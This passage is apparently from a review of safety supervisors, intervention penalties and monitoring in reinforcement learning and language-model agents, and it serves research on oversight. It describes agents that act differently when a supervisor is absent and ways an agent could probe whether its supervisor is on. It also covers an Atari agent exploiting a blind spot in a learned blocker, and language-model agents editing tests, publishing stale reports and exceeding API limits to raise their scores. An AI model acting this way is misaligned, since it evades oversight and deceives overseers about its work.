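return of any comparison policy − return of the policy ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

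P is the probability that the comparison policy would run into an intervention.

The first inequality depends on how the surrogate problem penalises interventions. A policy that triggers one gets −1 and nothing more, while an admissible action at that point would have earned at least zero, so each intervention lowers its return by at least 1. A policy within ε of the best return therefore triggers interventions with probability at most about ε. Without the supervisor, a failure can follow from an action the supervisor would have refused, which accounts for the ε, or from a series of actions it would have accepted. If each accepted action is no riskier than the backup's choice, the second kind of failure is no more likely than under the backup.

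Both inequalities are weaker guarantees than they seem. In an invented example with γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the highest possible return is 100. A policy within 1 point of the best return (ε = 1) would normally count as excellent, but the first inequality's upper bound on its failure probability is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. To keep the added risk below 1%, the policy would have to come within 0.01 of the best return, or one part in ten thousand. A designer usually can't establish how close a trained neural network is to the optimum, and so can't confirm that it meets this requirement.

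The failure probability is also discounted, so a policy that always fails at step 500 has a discounted failure probability of only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The discount factor must be much closer to 1 for a machine that has to run for hours.

The second inequality depends on how restrictive the supervisor is. If the best safe policy would run into an intervention 1% of the time, the trained policy may fall short by 2 points out of 100, plus ε. At 10%, the shortfall may reach 20 points, plus ε. A supervisor that is cautious around actions the task requires can therefore leave the agent with a worse policy, even after the supervisor is removed.

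In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction of the unsafe training runs that standard safe-learning methods had. Its final policies performed competitively and ran safely without the supervisor. This last result is more informative than a low intervention rate, because it measures how the agent behaves once the supervisor is removed. The experiments are also better evidence that SAILR works in practice than the guarantee is, though only for the tasks and conditions they covered.

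### The supervisor that faded out

The idea that an agent might stop needing its supervisor predates SAILR. The 2018 cruise-control study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the agent learned the system's constraints and that the supervisor gradually faded out.

A supervisor fades out in this sense when the agent makes fewer requests that need correcting. The penalty is meant to achieve this, and the result suggests that it did. But the supervisor still corrects the remaining requests, so a low intervention rate does not by itself show how often the agent would commit violations without it. In 2019, the same group tested the suspension agents with the supervisor off.

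### From interventions to violations

If the supervisor never lets a violation through, the share of *episodes* with at least one intervention is an upper limit on the unsupervised violation rate, as long as the conditions stay the same. When the same policy runs twice from the same starting state with the same disturbances, once with a supervisor and once without, the two runs are identical until the supervisor first intervenes. The unsupervised run can therefore contain a violation only after that point.

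The share of steps with an intervention is much less informative than the share of episodes with one. Suppose a supervisor intervenes 50 times in 100 episodes of 500 steps, which is 0.1% of steps. If all 50 interventions happen in one episode, at most 1% of unsupervised episodes will include a violation. If they are spread over 50 episodes, up to 50% could include one, even though the share of steps is the same.

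The number of test episodes matters, as it did for the suspension agents. It takes about 300 episodes without an intervention to show that the true share of episodes with an intervention is unlikely to exceed 1%, and about 3,000 to show the same for 0.1%. Training episodes are a poor substitute because the policy keeps changing and exploration noise causes some of the interventions.

A high rate does not prove the agent is dangerous either, because a cautious supervisor, like the water-tank shield, may correct an agent hundreds of times without preventing a single violation. The episode share then greatly overstates the risk. Only a test with the supervisor off, in simulation or somewhere harmless, can measure the actual risk.

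### Small errors and unfamiliar states

The upper limit holds only for the tested conditions, and even there a harmless-looking intervention can hide a serious mistake. In the braking example, suppose the policy has learned to request −0.9 m/s², just above the limit of about −0.95. The correction is tiny, so a squared-distance penalty is almost zero. A designer looking at the average discrepancy would conclude that the agent had learned the constraint almost perfectly.

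With the supervisor off, the car carries out the −0.9 action. Half a second later, it has about 9 cm less than it needs to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. Neural networks seldom reproduce a sharp limit exactly, so errors of this size are likely wherever the best action lies on the edge of the safe set. Training the agent with a slightly stricter limit than necessary would leave room for these errors.

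With the supervisor off, an error can also put the car in a state that the agent never visited during training, when the supervisor kept the car inside the safe set at every step. The agent has had no practice at recovering from its mistakes, so its next request could be anything. One small error can therefore lead to a larger one. The supervisor prevents this by stopping each error on the step where it occurs.

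Krasowski and colleagues note that unsupervised agents may sometimes learn more about how the environment behaves, because they explore unsafe actions too. This drawback of supervision is greater in Dyna-SAuR, whose supervisor keeps the agent away from anything unfamiliar to the model as well as from danger. Removing that supervisor would expose the agent to the states it has the least data about.

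Some states are missing from training because they are rare. If a dangerous combination of bumps occurs in one episode in a thousand, a training run of 100 episodes has less than a 10% chance of including it. If training misses it, the agent receives no penalty for mishandling it, and a short test will probably miss it too. Tseng's learned supervisor failed for a related reason, when the cart accelerated into situations that the first stage of training had rarely covered.

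### When the conditions change

A trained policy has learned the limits that applied during training. Suppose rain reduces the car's maximum braking from 3 to 2.5 m/s². At 10 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle, the car needs the full 20 m to stop, so the only admissible action is to brake as hard as possible. A supervisor that is given the reduced braking value recalculates the limit and enforces it.

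An agent on its own doesn't make this calculation. If it learned that −0.95 was just enough, it will request −0.95 again. Half a second later, the car needs about 18 m to stop and has about 15 m left, so it hits the obstacle at nearly 4 m/s even if it then brakes fully. The agent could have driven thousands of episodes in dry weather without an intervention.

The supervisor will also approve the −0.95 if its model doesn't account for the rain. But a designer can fix that by correcting one number in the model, whereas the agent needs either new training, or an observation of the road surface and enough experience of wet roads to use it.

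### The absent supervisor

The agents described so far had no way of knowing whether a supervisor was present. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early experiment in which the agent can tell. The experiment, called the absent supervisor, is one of a set of small grid puzzles for testing learning agents. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A shortcut crosses a punishment square. The agent loses 30 points for crossing this square in the half of episodes when a supervisor is present, but there is no penalty in the other half, when the supervisor is absent.

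The designers wanted the agent to take the long way round every time, so they also scored it with a hidden measure that deducted the 30 points whether or not the supervisor was there. Two learning agents, A2C and Rainbow (a refinement of the deep Q-network), learned to go round when the supervisor was present and to cross when it was absent. This was the best possible behaviour under the reward they received. They had learned when the penalty applied, but they had no way to learn from their training that the square was bad in itself.

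This supervisor penalises actions but never blocks them, so the task doesn't directly test the systems described above. It does isolate a weakness they share. An agent trained with penalties learns when it will be penalised. If there is a visible sign that someone is checking, the agent can learn to be cautious only when it sees that sign.

SAILR, four years later, avoids this failure by applying the penalty in every training episode and then running the policy in the same environment. Since the penalty is always present during training, the agent has no reason to link it to a sign that the supervisor is on. But SAILR's guarantee assumes that the policy receives the same kind of observations after the supervisor is removed. If a status light on the dashboard goes out at that moment, the agent is in a situation that its training didn't cover, and the guarantee no longer applies to its behaviour.

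Later research also found that the problem can arise without a supervisor. In *goal misgeneralisation*, which researchers demonstrated in 2022, an agent remains just as capable under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, one that had fit its training. Krasowski and colleagues cite this work and warn that in other environments an intervention penalty could fail altogether, either for the same reason or because the agent exploits the reward.

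Hiding the status light may not be enough, because an agent with a memory can check whether the supervisor is on. In the braking example, it could request an acceleration of 0 and watch whether the car slows from 10 m/s to about 9.5 m/s in the next half-second, which happens only if the supervisor is on. A large penalty discourages this check during training, but a small one may leave it worthwhile. To find out whether an agent has learned to do this, a designer has to switch the supervisor off during some of the tests and compare the agent's requests with the supervisor on and off.

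## What changes when the supervisor is a person, a set of norms or a program checking a language-model agent?

Most of the supervisors described so far could use a model of the machine to calculate which actions were admissible. Nobody has such a model for a video game seen as pixels, a duty of benevolence or an office workflow, so the supervisor has to be a person, a rulebook or a checking program. When that supervisor is wrong about an action, the agent learns from the mistake as it would from a correct penalty.

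### Missed actions and wrongful refusals

A supervisor can miss an inadmissible action. Suppose an agent can take a permitted route with a reward of 6 or one of two forbidden shortcuts, A and B, each with a reward of 10. The supervisor never recognises B but always blocks A, which changes A's reward to −20. Early in training, 99 of every 100 attempts to take a shortcut are for A, so the supervisor catches 99% of them. But B has a higher reward than the permitted route, so the agent learns to take B every time and the catch rate falls to zero.

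Random misses do much less damage. If the supervisor recognised both shortcuts but overlooked 1% of requests by chance, a shortcut would earn 0.99 × (−20) + 0.01 × 10 = −19.7 on average, and the agent would keep to the permitted route. Random misses only raise the penalty needed, as in the earlier rule for partial detection, but no penalty is large enough to deter the agent from using a blind spot it can find repeatedly.

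A supervisor can also refuse a good action. Suppose the best action is permitted and worth 10, and the next best is worth 6. On 30% of requests for the best action, the supervisor wrongly substitutes the next best and subtracts a penalty p. Requesting the best action then earns on average

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (6 − p) = 8.8 − 0.3p

Without a penalty, the agent keeps requesting the best action and earns 8.8. If the penalty p is above about 9.3, it does better by giving that action up. With a penalty of 20, it therefore earns 6, although it could earn 8.8 in ordinary reward under the same faulty supervisor. This supervisor breaks an assumption behind the earlier result that a penalty leaves the best policy unchanged.

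Wrongful refusals also make up a larger share of the penalties as the agent improves. If a supervisor misjudges 1% of good actions and 1% of bad ones, 1% of the penalties are undeserved when half the agent's actions are bad, but 91% are undeserved when only one action in a thousand is bad.

### Human blocking in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment without being skilled at the games. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not die on the first level, which mostly means staying away from the Coyote. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

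Two of the authors oversaw the agents, with the games slowed down. For each observation, the system recorded the screen, the requested action and whether the person blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker learned from these records, then took over and ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker scores each action and blocks those above a threshold. A lower threshold allows fewer harmful actions but blocks more harmless ones. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game. After blocking an action, the Blocker either executes one that the person specified in advance or makes the agent choose again, with a penalty for each blocked choice. It never blocks the action with the lowest score, so the agent always has an action available.

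In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe and the agents still played well. The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. That agent was a demanding test of the Blocker's reliability, although the zone's boundary was simple.

The baseline agents received penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked their actions. The penalty exceeded the highest achievable return by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so causing a catastrophe could never produce a net gain. The agents still never stopped causing them. In Space Invaders, the software clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large.

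Saunders and colleagues traced the Pong failures to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it has learned when it stops meeting the relevant examples. They showed this by counting how often the supervised agent requested a catastrophic action, per episode:

| How the agent chose actions | Learning still on | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
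| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off the learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. A designer who plans to remove a supervisor would therefore do well to stop the learning first.

### How Road Runner got past the Blocker

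An agent playing Road Runner can gain points by letting its character die at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where scoring is easier than on the second. The Blocker was supposed to make this impossible.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. This position looks unlike the others in the game, so the Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger. The agent found the gap through random exploration, which didn't require understanding the Blocker. Exploration led to a death that the Blocker didn't prevent, and the extra points reinforced the behaviour, as with shortcut B.

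Some of the deaths were due to labelling mistakes by the human overseers. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to the one death per 10,000 frames mentioned earlier.

The amount of human time depends on how often the agent attempts something catastrophic:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

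In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Catastrophes were frequent because an untrained agent often wanders into the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting the same number of examples would take about 110 days. So a penalty that works quickly makes the Blocker's training data scarcer.

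Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch an agent play Montezuma's Revenge for at least a year, because the game has ledges in many rooms and the agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. To shorten this, they suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the agent nears danger or an unfamiliar situation. The second option leaves much the same problem, because the program that decides when to call must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe.

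### Learning from takeovers

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses no task reward. A person watches the robot and takes over when it is doing badly. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot learns behaviour that makes takeovers rare.

The method relies on people being better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them. For example, a safety driver may brake hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid that situation. The critic can also lower the value of the earlier steps that led to it.

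With a person supervising, the method trained a physical robot arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The arm succeeded every time after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes in all. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of bad supervision in simulation. Their simulated expert took over about 95% of the time when its own action was better than the agent's by some margin, and about 5% of the time otherwise, so it sometimes missed a needed takeover and sometimes took over unnecessarily. They compared it with an expert that took over at random times, and with HG-DAgger, a method that imitates the expert's corrections. The table gives results for the least skilled experts, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

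| Task (expert's own score) | Well-timed takeovers | Random takeovers | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand (about 10) | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walking (about 20) | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopping (about 15) | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

When the simulated experts took over at the right moments, the agents they supervised far outperformed them. This comparison favours the method, because a simulated expert could perform poorly but still judge actions very well. It used a separate estimate of how good each action was to decide when to step in. When Luo and colleagues made that estimate less accurate, the trained agents performed worse.

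Real people are less reliable judges. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person. This is a good reason not to copy every correction. It also suggests that some takeovers were unnecessary, and a method like RLIF would penalise the robot for those too.

Without a task reward, a robot could also avoid takeovers by doing nothing, so the supervisor has to step in for lack of progress as well as for danger, as the participants in *Q-OIL* did.

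Other recent work tries to learn more from each takeover or to reduce the number needed. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies each correction to several predicted future steps as well as the current one, assuming the person would correct them all in the same way. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it would presumably also spread a mistaken correction to those future steps. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a second learning agent decide when to intervene and keeps the person as a backstop.

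### Rules with exceptions

Legal and ethical rules often have exceptions and use abstract terms. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) presents a supervisor that can reason with such rules. It uses *regulative norms*, which state what the agent must, must not or may do, and *constitutive norms*, which define terms in the form "x counts as y".

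A traffic example from the follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), uses both kinds:

- a car must not proceed at a red light;
- turning right counts as proceeding;
- a car may turn right at a red light if it is safe;
- moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe.

The supervisor represents such norms in *defeasible deontic logic*. "Deontic" means the logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. "Defeasible" means a conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. For example, the first two norms together forbid a car to turn right on red. The permission overrides this prohibition if the road is clear, but if a cyclist is half a metre away, the permission doesn't apply and the turn remains forbidden.

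At each step, the supervisor translates the situation into facts, adds the norms and runs a theorem prover, a program that derives what follows from the facts and norms. It removes every action the norms forbid, and the agent's policy chooses the best remaining action. This is action masking, applied after the agent has finished training.

Neufeld and colleagues tested it on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man. In the ordinary game, swallowing a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The vegan norm forbids eating them. Because the ghosts move unpredictably, any move that could bring Pac-Man into the same cell as a scared ghost counts as eating it.

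Sometimes every available action breaks a norm, for instance when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then scores each action by the number of norms it satisfies minus the number it breaks. The agent takes the highest-scoring action, and its policy settles ties. The score gives a trivial breach the same weight as a grave one.

Over 100 games, a policy trained to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.7 ghosts per game without the supervisor and none with it. Its average score fell from 1,504 to 1,212 with the supervisor, but it won slightly more often. In a "vegetarian" version, which protects only the blue ghost, Pac-Man still ate one blue ghost in 100 games. The log contained two situations the supervisor could not handle. Pac-Man could get stuck in a corner, or eat the power pellet and the ghost in the same move, in which case the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor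 checked.

The supervisor checks only the next move, as did the one-step test that failed for the braking car. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm against entering the dangerous spots when a ghost is near. This norm works as a rough, hand-made safe set. The violations disappeared, and the average score fell from 1,414 to 1,336.

### From judgements to punishments

In the follow-up, Neufeld used the same judgements to train the agent. During training, the supervisor lets every action through, but the agent receives a fixed punishment whenever the theorem prover can derive that the chosen action is forbidden.

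The agent separately estimates future game score and future punishment, and Neufeld tried two ways of combining the estimates. One is a weighted sum. The other gives the norms strict priority by having the agent choose the action with the highest expected score from among those with the least expected punishment.

Neufeld argues that the size of the punishment is irrelevant, because doubling it doubles every punishment estimate and leaves their order unchanged. This is right for strict priority, but with a weighted sum, a designer who halves the punishment has to double its weight to get the same behaviour.

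On a small maze with one ghost, both versions learned the same policy. The table gives averages over 1,000 test games.

| Training | Supervisor in the test | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Punishment | off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| No punishment | on | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Punishment | on | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Few experiments report all four combinations of supervisor and punishment. The supervisor alone stopped the eating but ruined the agent's play, because the policy had learned to rely on moves it could no longer make. The punishment alone cut the eating to a sixth. Together they produced the best play and almost complete compliance, so the punishment was useful even when the supervisor was enforcing the norm.

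However, the unpunished agent first encountered the supervisor during the test. The experiment did not include an agent trained with blocking but no punishment. Such an agent might also have learned to play well, as the agents in *FAITH* did.

In a larger maze with two ghosts, the punished agent without a supervisor ate 0.034 ghosts per game, an unpunished agent with a supervisor ate 0.043, and an agent with both punishment and a supervisor ate 0.021. The punished agent had learned to avoid some of the positions where every move breaks the norm, which a supervisor that only reacts cannot do. The version with strict priority never left its starting position, where it ran no risk of breaking the norm.

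Neufeld then added permission to eat blue ghosts. The punished agent kept avoiding both colours, although the supervisor no longer penalised it for eating blue ones. Its inputs counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colour, so punishments for eating orange ghosts also lowered its estimate of the value of eating blue ones. When the agent had a separate input for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game. An agent can therefore learn to avoid permitted actions even when its supervisor judges every action correctly.

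The fixed punishment also doesn't reflect how serious a breach is. Suppose a courier must deliver on time and, failing that, must warn the customer. Once the delivery is late, warning the customer is better than doing nothing, but Neufeld's scheme would punish both equally. Neufeld suggests that such cases may need graded punishments.

### Language-model agents and forbidden tool calls

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a web service or a program that runs tests. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which breaking a stated rule earns a higher reward than keeping it.

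In the API task, the model completes jobs with local computation and requests to an external service. The instructions limit requests, but the service still answers those over the limit, and the extra requests produce genuine work. In the validation task, the model repairs software and publishes evidence that the software passes its tests. It can raise its score without doing the repair by changing the tests or publishing an old report. Other tasks involve sharing out resources, repairing monitored services and keeping score records.

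Shen verifies each task with two reference solutions. One meets the goal within the rules, which shows that the model can always complete the task properly. The other breaks a rule and earns more than any compliant solution could, so the model has an incentive to break the rule.

The program that simulates the workflow also detects the violations, from a record of every call. In the API task it keeps a running total u. A call that uses q requests breaks the rule if

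u + q > A

where A is the permitted number. Spreading requests over several accounts doesn't help when the limit is shared, and a billing credit lowers the invoice but not the total. In the validation task, the program records which version of the software each report covers. Editing the software makes earlier reports out of date, and publishing one of those remains a violation even if the model later replaces it.

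The model's tools cannot change these records or the checks. Since the program can read the full state of the simulated workflow, it should make far fewer mistakes than an image classifier, but few real workplaces keep such complete records. As with any checker, a penalised model may learn to satisfy the checker instead of the rule.

### A penalty on the whole attempt

Shen's program never blocks a call. It lets the model finish, then subtracts a fixed amount if the record contains any violation:

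reward = task reward − λ × (1 if the model broke a rule, otherwise 0)

The penalty weight λ was 1. If the supervisor doesn't block violations, λ has to exceed the reward gained by committing one, as in the earlier shortcut example. In one software-release task, the best compliant reward was 0.87 and a known violation earned 0.91, which the penalty reduces to −0.09.

A penalty on a single action shows which action was at fault. Suppose the model makes 20 calls and the twelfth exceeds the limit. An intervention penalty would apply to the twelfth call, but Shen's penalty lowers the reward for the whole attempt, including the 19 acceptable calls. The learning algorithm, GRPO, therefore has to single out the forbidden call by comparing attempts. It samples several attempts at the same task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Harmless calls appear in both penalised and unpenalised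 attempts, so the effects on them tend to cancel out over time, whereas the forbidden call appears only in penalised attempts.

The penalty has no effect when every attempt in a group breaks a rule, because subtracting 1 from each reward also lowers the group's average by 1 and leaves the relative rewards unchanged. If the model breaks a rule in 90% of attempts, a group of eight has a 43% chance of containing no compliant attempt.

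A single penalty on the whole attempt stays the same however many times the model breaks the rules. A model that has gone one request over the limit loses nothing more by going fifty over, and the extra work still earns reward. If each forbidden call were penalised, the total would grow with every violation. But judging the whole attempt suits rules about sequences, where each call looks harmless and only the combination breaks the rule.

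### Compliance and useful work

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, with and without the penalty, and compared both versions with the original. Each model made 48 attempts at a set of 24 API tasks under a tight limit on requests, and another 48 under a generous one. A *profitable* violation earned more than any compliant attempt could. Real work is scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Base model | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
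|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limit: completed without violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Tight limit: any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Tight limit: profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tight limit: real work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Generous limit: real work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three models reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from violations. Ordinary training made the model more productive but much less compliant. The model trained with the penalty did more work than the base model when it had permission, but hardly more when it didn't. It had evidently learned to adjust to the limit rather than avoid external requests altogether. In one pair of attempts, it made 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the generous one.

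These figures come from one model and one penalty weight. The 8.3% rate is four violations in 48 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

In the validation task, the model trained on task reward broke the rules in all 48 attempts, and its repair work fell to 0.208 even when it had wider permission. The model trained with the penalty broke no rules and did 0.813 of the work. The penalty prevented the cheating here, but training still left the model somewhat less useful than the base model, which did 0.926.

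Adding the penalty late worked much less well. Shen took a model that had already learned to break the rules and trained it further, either on task reward alone or with the penalty. On the API task, it then broke a rule in 44 of 48 attempts with task reward alone and in 34 of 48 with the penalty. The late penalty may have worked less well partly because some groups of attempts included no compliant ones. A designer who expects such shortcuts should apply the penalty from the start, even if few training tasks reward them. When only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, the model trained on task reward still reached a 97.9% rate of profitable violations on the API task.

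Shen also tested whether training on resource limits carried over to unfamiliar work, in which the models had to release software while its owner changed the rules on evidence and approval. The model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 67.2% for the base model and 53.1% for the model trained on task reward. When permission to use an outside vendor also changed midway, the figures were 56.3%, 42.2% and 45.3% respectively.

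The benefit was smaller in the other direction, from the validation task to sharing out resources. The model trained with the penalty broke a rule in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the base model, while the model trained on task reward did so in 46. On that task, the penalty stopped training from increasing violations but didn't reduce them below the base model's level.
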